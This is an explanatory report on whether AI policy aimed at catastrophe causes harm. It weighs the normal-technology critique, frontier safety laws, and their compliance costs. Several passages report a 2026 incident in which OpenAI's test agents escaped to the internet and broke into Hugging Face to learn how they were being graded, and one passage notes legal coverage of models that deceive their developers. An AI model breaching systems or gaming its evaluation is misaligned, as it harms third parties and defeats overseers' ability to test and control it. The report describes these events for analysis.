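# Does AI policy aimed at catastrophe cause harm? The critics' claims and the record from 2023 to 2026

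## What harms do critics blame on catastrophe-driven AI policy?

Catastrophe-driven AI policy covers the laws, rules, public spending and company commitments motivated mainly by the fear that advanced artificial intelligence will kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. It became a public political issue in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Governments have since written reporting rules for developers of the most powerful models, set up institutes to test those models, and collected safety promises from companies. Supporters consider most of these measures late and weak, while critics say the measures themselves cause harm.

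The dispute is now about legislation. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and many of them want binding limits, while Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. The bills surveyed in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* in November, wants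 Congress to pause advanced development without waiting for the new year.

The critics come from very different backgrounds. Some study the discrimination and fraud that AI already causes, while others defend civil liberties, write open-source software or run technology companies. Their main claims follow.

- Talk of extinction pushes aside the damage AI does today. Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the policy conversation that September, as they had about once a year since the 2023 letter.
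- Rules built around superintelligence shield the largest companies. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objected to tech leaders who call a godlike machine inevitable and present themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. When regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, the usual name for the result is regulatory capture.
- Alarm about all-powerful AI feeds the race between the United States and China. The columnist behind ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argued that once people present AI as unstoppable, adopting it becomes a contest between superpowers, and questions about evidence or cost sound like resistance to progress.
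- Limits on who may build powerful AI lead to surveillance, because somebody has to watch the data centres. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.
- The same limits make AI more secret. If only a few companies may build the best models, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.
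- Safety laws cost too much. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants one light federal standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.
- Pauses and withheld models throw away growth and help rivals. Trump is the most powerful person to hold this view; he sees the industry, AP reported, as critical for global competition and an engine of the stock market.

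Critics also make two narrower complaints. They say that Britain focused on frontier safety instead of passing binding law, and that wealthy donors have bought undemocratic influence over policy.

### The normal-technology argument

Most of these claims describe side effects. Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a theory of why policy aimed at catastrophe should be expected to backfire, and several of the other complaints follow from that theory.

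These critics see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They think it may transform society, but slowly, because people and organisations have to rebuild their work around it. Electricity's gains took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to appear in factory productivity figures. Over a period that long, the critics expect people to stay in control of AI and the main dangers to come from how people choose to use it. Those users may include terrorists, hackers, governments that spy on citizens, and companies whose ordinary pursuit of profit deepens inequality.

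The rival view is that a superintelligence could escape human control. Because the danger would come from the AI itself, the natural defence is to keep powerful systems in a few hands, under close government supervision. The natural defence against human misuse is instead to spread capability, so that hospitals and software maintainers have tools as good as the attackers', no supplier dominates, and several regulators share the work. A licensing regime that might help contain a superintelligence would therefore make the ordinary dangers worse by strengthening the few companies that hold licences. Releasing models openly helps society cope with AI if it is a normal technology, but could let an uncontrollable one loose.

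Narayanan and Kapoor reject both compromise and expected-value calculation, the two usual ways out of such a dilemma. They argue that compromise works for a few measures that help in either world, such as transparency, but that there is no useful midpoint between concentrating a technology and spreading it. Expected-value calculation means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, then picking the policy with the best total. An insurer can do this for car accidents because it has a long record of similar events, and a poker player can do it because the rules fix the odds. Estimates of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor fixed odds to rely on, and forecasters often differ by orders of magnitude.

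They recommend robustness instead. A government should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, and it should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They propose building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, which are hard to object to. They also include open model releases, while admitting that these might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue them cautiously and stay ready to change course. Open releases fit poorly with their own test, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a government that changed course could not fully undo its decision.

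They want governments to reject nonproliferation, which is any attempt to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on releasing model weights. Their first objection is that nonproliferation is very hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already public, states can easily afford to train them, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. Malicious actors can ignore a licence requirement. Inspectors can monitor data centres as long as training needs very large ones, but as the cost falls they must monitor more and smaller sites, and the restrictions have to become "increasingly draconian" to have any effect.

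Their second objection is that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. When thousands of applications run on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, as when worms spread through Windows computers worldwide in the 2000s. A society that has relied on keeping models scarce also has no other defence when someone steals a model or an adversary trains its own.

Kapoor and Narayanan sharpened the argument in May 2026, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson. In his own essay, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised their work highly and then asked what would follow if it was wrong; he concluded that AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. The two replied by defining the word. An intervention is more extraordinary the more of these marks it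 has:

1. It is precautionary, restricting activity because of harm that people anticipate and have not yet seen, particularly where a less restrictive remedy exists.
2. It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, for instance a company whose general-purpose tool a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders.

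On this scale they rate voluntary testing before release as mild and chip export controls as modest, but they worry that such measures will lead to stricter ones. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so mild measures gain only months. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open models, then remote access to closed ones, then license releases in general. The critics think supporters of the first step should say where they would stop.

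The historical precedents critics cite give their case mixed support. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked to the extent it did because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Critics argue that AI has no such bottleneck. In the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption software, proposed a back door into private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode shows overreach, but the government's retreat is evidence against the idea that such controls become permanent. Critics also cite Washington's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as an early example in AI. That example is weak because the designation grew out of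 a dispute over military use of the company's models and had little to do with keeping dangerous AI scarce.

### What defenders answer

The fullest reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), first disputes the premise. The project's forecasters expect that within two to ten years, AI systems will be doing enough AI research to improve themselves in a loop. Slow adoption of new tools by hospitals or law firms would then protect nobody, because the dangerous developments would happen inside the companies that build the models, which adopt their own products at once.

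The AI Futures Project's strongest point does not depend on that forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment (AI that acts against its makers' intentions, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk whose true probability might be zero, and contrasted it with nuclear war. The project answered that forecasts of nuclear war are also guesses. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The project also pointed to early 2020, when many people dismissed the possibility of a global COVID pandemic because it still required unproven assumptions. By the time those assumptions were proven, it was too late to prepare. The project argued that people who demand certainty about AI risk getting it too late as well.

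They anticipate the complaint that they chose one alarm that came true over the many that did not, and reply that they ask only for ordinary judgement under uncertainty. That seems fair, but the COVID case supports acting early and doesn't show which action to take. Someone could fully accept it and spend the money on screening orders of synthetic DNA, which is a resilience measure.

On nonproliferation, the AI Futures writers also reply that handing out more AI for defence does not help if the defender's AI is misaligned as well as the attacker's. They doubt that a government can respond faster to a shock when nobody controls the technology, since sanctions on a terrorist group are easier to tighten when there are a few large banks than when there are thousands of cryptocurrencies. They call part of the dilemma a strawman because few safety groups, if any, want to ban open models and leave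 corporate ones alone. They argue that restrictions on the largest companies, or a treaty between Washington and Beijing, would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk from misaligned systems. Whether real laws have worked that way is a factual question that Narayanan and Kapoor's theory cannot answer in advance.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who is sympathetic to the normal-technology frame, reviewed the work for Jotwell in June 2026. He agreed that the burden of proof lies with those who say AI will be unlike every earlier technology, but objected that resilience does too little about the power of the leading companies. Both catastrophe-driven policy and resilience have therefore been criticised over concentration of power.

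In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, reached the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. Two months later Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast abilities such as hacking would improve. They kept their larger view. The agents hid their tracks poorly and did little damage before the incident became public, which is how Kapoor and Narayanan expect trouble with AI to appear. One incident is weak evidence for that expectation, because a more capable system might be better at concealment.

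The two sides disagree about less than the titles of their essays suggest. Both favour transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reports, and the AI Futures writers described their opponents as perhaps "75% allies". In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also supported legal liability for what a company's agents do and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. The two sides still disagree about licences, bans on release and enforced pauses. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of environmental alarm, reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that the dangers are real but argues that the necessary remedies are more readily available and less sweeping than people who predict catastrophe suppose.

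### The terms and the events

Whether a given law belongs with the mild measures or the sweeping ones depends on a few technical features.

A training compute threshold determines which models a rule covers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Lawmakers often set it at 10^26 operations. They use compute as a proxy for capability because developers can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The proxy becomes less accurate as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier AI statute is a law that places duties on the developers of the most compute-intensive models.

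An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse a request or cut off a user. The developer of an open model permanently gives up that control, but outside researchers can examine the model's inner workings.

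A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Companies may write one voluntarily, or a law can require it. One example of such a law is Utah's proposed HB 286, which Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes. The bill covered developers that train models above 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and their employees would have gained the right to sue over retaliation.

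A policy's legal force matters as much as its content. A statute binds companies until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order mostly directs the government's own agencies, and the next president can cancel it. Only a company's reputation and interests hold it to a voluntary commitment, such as the September accord. In the United States, a federal law can also preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter, either entirely or by setting a floor that states can exceed. Most of the American dates after mid-2025 in the table below come from Broadband Breakfast, and the June 2026 entry comes from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

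| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter | None |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report on models trained above 10^26 operations | Executive order; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park | Voluntary declaration |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force, with duties phased in over several years | Statute |
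| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first frontier safety bill | Not adopted |
| July 2025 | US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Not adopted |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which requires published safety frameworks | Statute |
| December 2025 | Trump directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | Executive order 14365 |
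| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act for frontier developers | Statute |
| February 2026 | White House opposes Utah's HB 286, which later dies in the state Senate | Not adopted |
| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Proposal |
| June 2026 | House draft would preempt state AI laws for three years | Proposal |
| July 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Pending bill |
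| September 2026 | Trump and six technology chiefs sign the AI accord | Voluntary |
| November 2026 | Democrats win Congress; Trahan outlines a FRONTIER Act that lets stricter state laws survive | Pending bill |

### Four questions for each claim

A policy that could backfire in theory may not have done so in practice, so each claim of harm has to be checked against the same four questions.

1. Was the policy adopted? Many of the measures that alarm critics exist only as bills. HB 286 imposed no duty on anyone, and neither has a ban on superintelligence. A proposal can do harm by frightening investors or developers, but then the critic needs evidence of the fright.
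2. Did the harm occur, and how large was it? A forecast is not a harm. Of CCIA's $600 billion, about $561 billion is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, and the AI Futures Project pointed out that the overwhelming majority of such bills in an earlier year dealt with matters like bias, privacy and child pornography.
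3. Did concern about catastrophe cause it? Governments often have other motives. When members of Congress pushed for tighter chip export controls in November 2026, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, traced the push to a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia. Fear of a rival state explains that without any reference to extinction.
4. Would it have happened anyway? Companies keep their methods from competitors whether or not a safety rule exists, and the price of training a frontier model keeps the number of developers small. A policy may have catastrophe as its sincere motive and still add nothing to what commerce would have produced.

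A claim is *supported* when governments or companies adopted the policy, significant harm followed, concern about catastrophe was a main cause, and the harm would probably not have happened otherwise. It is *partly supported* when the harm is real but clearly smaller than critics say, or when catastrophe was one cause among several. It is *not supported* when the policy has been in place long enough for the harm to appear and it has not, or when something else explains the harm. It is *untested* when nobody adopted the policy, when the policy is too recent to judge, or when nobody has measured its effects. An untested claim may still prove right. A *supported* verdict does not show that the policy was a mistake, since a policy can cause harm and also prevent a greater one.

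## What have frontier AI laws cost, compared with what was predicted?

Few frontier AI laws have taken effect, so it is too early to check most predictions of what they would cost, even though spending on staff, lawyers and auditors should be the easiest of the critics' claims to measure. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 start in 2027. SB 1047, the California bill that drew the loudest warnings, never became law. Companies may spend money preparing for a law before it starts, but nobody can yet observe what complying with it costs.

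### What each law requires

SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, was the strictest of them. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. If a violation led to harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. Open-model developers feared liability for versions that other people had altered. In his veto, Governor Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and expense, without considering how people would use them.

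The next year, Wiener rebuilt his proposal around the findings of a state policy report that emphasised transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The resulting law, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits and the ban on risky releases.

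SB 53 has two tiers. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not punish safety staff who raise alarms. "Large" developers, those whose revenue together with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework, review it yearly and justify any material change within 30 days. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally.

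The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the reporting rules faces no fine under it.

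New York started with a broader bill. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in an attached memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Legislators agreed to rewrite the act, and she signed the replacement on March 27, 2026. The original text was therefore repealed before it could impose any costs.

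The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions and most of its duties, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls other parts a "marked departure". Developers get 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts, and must renew it every two years. It must also pay a share of the Department of Financial Services' costs of running the law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that fails to file its statement can owe $1,000 a day, and, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Accredited New York universities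 are exempt for academic research.

Illinois went furthest of the three states. The governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology legislation. The act has the same 72-hour deadline and fines as New York's law, and requires a yearly disclosure statement. Of the three laws, only this one makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) ranks this as the most significant difference. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the statute, but does not have to establish whether the model is safe. The company must publish a redacted copy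 of the report within 30 days.

The EU AI Act has a wider reach. Any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act has no revenue floor. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to adopt a framework much like California's and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the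 whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California requires developers to post their reports on a public website, while comparable European disclosures go to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Incident deadline | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost for a first violation | Vetoed |
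| SB 53, California | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency reports, quarterly summaries | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus disclosure statement and fees | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same as SB 53 | Same as New York, plus yearly outside audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure and fees January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
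| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary; risk testing for the largest | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

Europe's maximum penalty is by far the largest. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, it would be $1.95 billion, nearly 2,000 times California's cap for a single violation.

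The cost of obeying three state laws at once depends partly on how much they conflict, and the frontier laws conflict much less than some state laws on children's online safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the general worry of CCIA's Matt Schruers that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. His example of a real conflict was children's online safety, where some laws require age checks and also restrict the personal data needed to make them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three frontier laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their definitions are nearly identical, so one framework can serve in all three states, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents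 will ordinarily meet California's 15-day deadline too.

Some duplication remains. A large developer will owe quarterly summaries to three agencies, disclosure statements to two of them, and two sets of fees. If the federal government wrote an equivalent rule, all three states would accept an incident report filed under it, though Illinois would do so only if the rule also required audits.

### What people predicted

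Most of the warnings contained no numbers. OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 could slow innovation and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. A year later Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, in an article carried by Kiowa County Press, said SB 53 "risks stifling frontier model development" without improving safety. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) argued that large firms may be able to absorb the costs of state AI rules, but small companies and new entrants cannot. The letter concerned state AI regulation in general, much of which applies to small firms, but SB 53 does not apply to companies that only use AI or that train models below the computing threshold.

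Legislative fiscal analyses estimate only what a bill will cost the state. SB 53 went through a fiscal committee and passed without an appropriation. Its plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, takes effect only if a later budget funds it. New York and Illinois will recover the expense of administering their laws from developers, so even a careful estimate of either state's costs would not show the law's total cost.

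Percentage estimates of compliance costs usually come from the EU. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22% of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. The study, done for the Commission in 2021, covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It assumed a typical system costing €170,000 to develop and found that complying would cost about €29,000 a year. The Commission's original proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models, which the Parliament and member states added during negotiations, so the official impact assessment did not estimate their cost. The 17% figure can't be scaled up to a $100 million training run, which would imply a compliance cost of $17 million, because the cost of documenting a model does not rise in proportion to the cost of training it.

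Another widely repeated forecast is that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its SB 205. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites this projection from the Common Sense Institute. The law deals with algorithmic discrimination and did not arise from fear of catastrophe, so any costs it has should count against policy on present harms.

CCIA's estimate of $600 billion is by far the largest. It comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener. He attributed $39 billion of it to cheaper federal contracts. CCIA's own research had found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and Wagener assumed that uniform national rules would increase adoption by 20%. He multiplied the two to get a 3% gain, then applied that to $1.3 trillion of professional services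 over ten years.

The rest is tax revenue, which Wagener estimated from a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It projects that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. He multiplied each year's gain by 17.3%, the share of output that the federal government has historically collected, and added up the decade.

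In his table, Wagener attributes the whole 1.5% to preemption, but the projection was of everything AI would add to the economy. Attributing all of it to preemption makes sense only if state laws would otherwise hold AI's contribution at zero until 2035. Wagener himself makes the milder claim that without preemption, adoption would probably slow significantly, pushing most of the benefits beyond the ten-year window. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, a share chosen only for illustration, the extra revenue would be $56 billion.

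Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, from a list last updated on July 10. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI law, and California passed it in September, so none of the 131 was a frontier law. In another version of the calculation, Wagener estimated savings of up to $269 billion, with more from procurement and far less from taxes. The totals differ by more than half, although Wagener used the same general approach for both.

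None of these figures is a forecast of what SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 or the European duties for general-purpose models would cost the companies they cover. The critics' more specific predictions, that engineers would leave California and that model development would slow, can be compared with what happened.

### What has happened so far

No developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with SB 53 or the European rules, or how many people it employs to do so. California has published no such figure either. The public record does not allow even a rough estimate of the costs.

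In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 and said it would keep its older voluntary safety policy alongside it. Maintaining both documents adds paperwork, though only a modest amount for a company that had already written the first. California is still working out how to implement its part of the law. More than a year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treated the state's implementation choices as consequential for other governments.

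The number of incidents companies have reported under SB 53 is not public. The act exempts individual reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, beginning January 1, 2027.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the best-known incident of 2026, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that Wiener regards the narrowing of his original bill as a mistake. Under SB 53, an incident generally counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. It also counts if a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The law therefore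 seems to have imposed no reporting duty in this case, and so no reporting cost.

Enforcement has come through other laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit relied on a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law. Those claims did not need SB 53, so OpenAI's legal bills and any judgment against it would not be costs of the frontier statute. Bonta also played down "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a company culture that put growth first. By early December, no fine had become public under SB 53 or under the European rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission had been able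 to enforce with fines for only four months.

No developer is known to have kept a model out of California because of SB 53, which gives no official the power to block a release. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. That is a clearer example of a missing product, but Meta's dispute with European authorities was over privacy law and the use of people's posts as training data, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin for another year. The New York and Illinois rules against operating without a current disclosure statement could in principle lead a company to withdraw, but the first statements are not due until 2027.

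The prediction that capital and talent would leave California looks poor so far. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital related to the industry in 2026. The newspaper says this was about 90% of all American venture capital and three times what all other states received combined. Those comparisons cannot both be right, since 90% would be nine times the rest, but either would mean that California received most of the money. About half of the $366 billion was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which SB 53 covers.

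This evidence is limited because investment depends on what people expect AI to earn, and a boom this large would hide the effect of a law that cost each developer a few million dollars, or even one that discouraged a handful of smaller firms. But the boom is much harder to reconcile with the claim that a disclosure statute would stifle frontier development. SB 1047's critics could fairly answer that they were describing a harsher bill, which was never tested.

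### How a fixed cost falls on different companies

Critics are right that compliance costs are proportionally higher for smaller companies, because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Each must write one framework, run one reporting channel and, in Illinois, pay for one audit.

Suppose all this costs $2 million a year, an invented figure used only to show the effect of scale. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance, and one with $65 billion would spend about 0.003%. As long as both companies pay the same amount, the smaller one's burden is 130 times heavier relative to revenue, whatever the true cost. At $20 million, the smaller company would spend 4% of its revenue, which might matter to its investors.

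Real compliance costs would vary somewhat between companies. A company that releases more models must publish more reports and run more assessments, and one with thousands of employees has more people to notify. New York will charge developers "pro rata shares" of its administrative expenses, but the fee provision does not define the basis for dividing them. If the state divides them in proportion to revenue, the biggest companies will pay most of the total. An equal charge for each developer would be a fixed cost, like the $2 million above.

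Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less avoid most of the burden, but the requirements jump above that line. A developer with $499 million in revenue last year need only publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents. If its revenue reaches $501 million this year, next year it must also publish a safety framework and risk summaries and make quarterly filings. A start-up with billions in funding but little revenue stays in the lighter tier, which favors new entrants but means a well-financed company could train a dangerous model without publishing a safety framework. SB 53 allows for correction by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

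Revenue may be the wrong yardstick for a young company, which pays its bills mostly with investors' money. Training cost is an alternative. The hypothetical $2 million is 2% of the cost of a $100 million training run, the threshold at which SB 1047 would have covered a model. A developer that could afford the run would be unlikely to cancel it over that expense, although the delay might bother it more than the money.

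### Were developers doing this already?

Defenders reply that these laws mostly turned existing practice into legal requirements. The California Legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. New York's legislature made the same finding in nearly the same words, so the two are not independent evidence, and a legislature defending its own bill has a reason to describe the burden as light. But the claim has other support. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before SB 53, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks. SB 53 also lets developers include their transparency reports in longer documents, such as the system cards that leading companies were already publishing with new models.

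For those duties the extra cost to a large developer is probably small. The defence is weaker for other duties. Before SB 53, no state required a quarterly account of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, or an anonymous channel for safety staff with monthly updates on each complaint. Companies could also change a voluntary policy without explaining why, but SB 53 makes them publish a justification and makes breaking their own framework punishable. New York's fees and Illinois' audits will add costs beyond those of voluntary practice. At the December panel, Schruers asked what an AI audit would measure and against which standard. Auditors will find it hard to price the work until that question has a settled answer.

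If SB 53 merely repeated what companies were already doing, as this defence holds, it cost them little but also did little to protect the public beyond making their promises enforceable. However, the legislature found that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. The law required something new of those companies, and they presumably paid more to comply.

Companies' voluntary spending on their frameworks is separate from the cost of the laws. They wrote the frameworks largely because they, or people pressing them, feared catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so the spending is a cost of concern about catastrophe even where no law caused it. No company seems to have published how much it spent on this either.

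OpenAI's position in August 2026 is the closest thing to a regulated company's assessment of the burden. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company, which had fought SB 1047 two years earlier, wanted SB 53 expanded to make developers monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A company that found the existing duties crippling would be unlikely to ask for more. But OpenAI's own agents had just breached Hugging Face's security in this way, so the company had every reason to look cooperative, and fixed costs are least of a problem for developers of its size.

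Making a framework enforceable may also weaken it, an effect that compliance budgets won't show. Under SB 53, a developer chooses what to promise and can then be fined for breaking the promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. The law limits this by requiring large developers to cover ten topics and publicly explain material changes, but it sets no minimum level of safety that a framework must reach. By comparing successive versions of a company's framework, legislators could see whether its promises are getting vaguer and whether they are specific enough for Illinois' auditors, who will check compliance with the frameworks from 2028.

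## Have safety rules restricted open-weight models and academic research?

No frontier safety law in force in the United States or the European Union bans developers from publishing model weights, and hardly any university researchers train models large enough to be covered by the American laws. In 2024, critics had good reason to expect tighter restrictions, because early drafts of SB 1047 would have imposed duties that developers of open-weight models could not have met. American and Chinese trade controls now come closest to limiting open models, but they are only partly motivated by fear of catastrophe.

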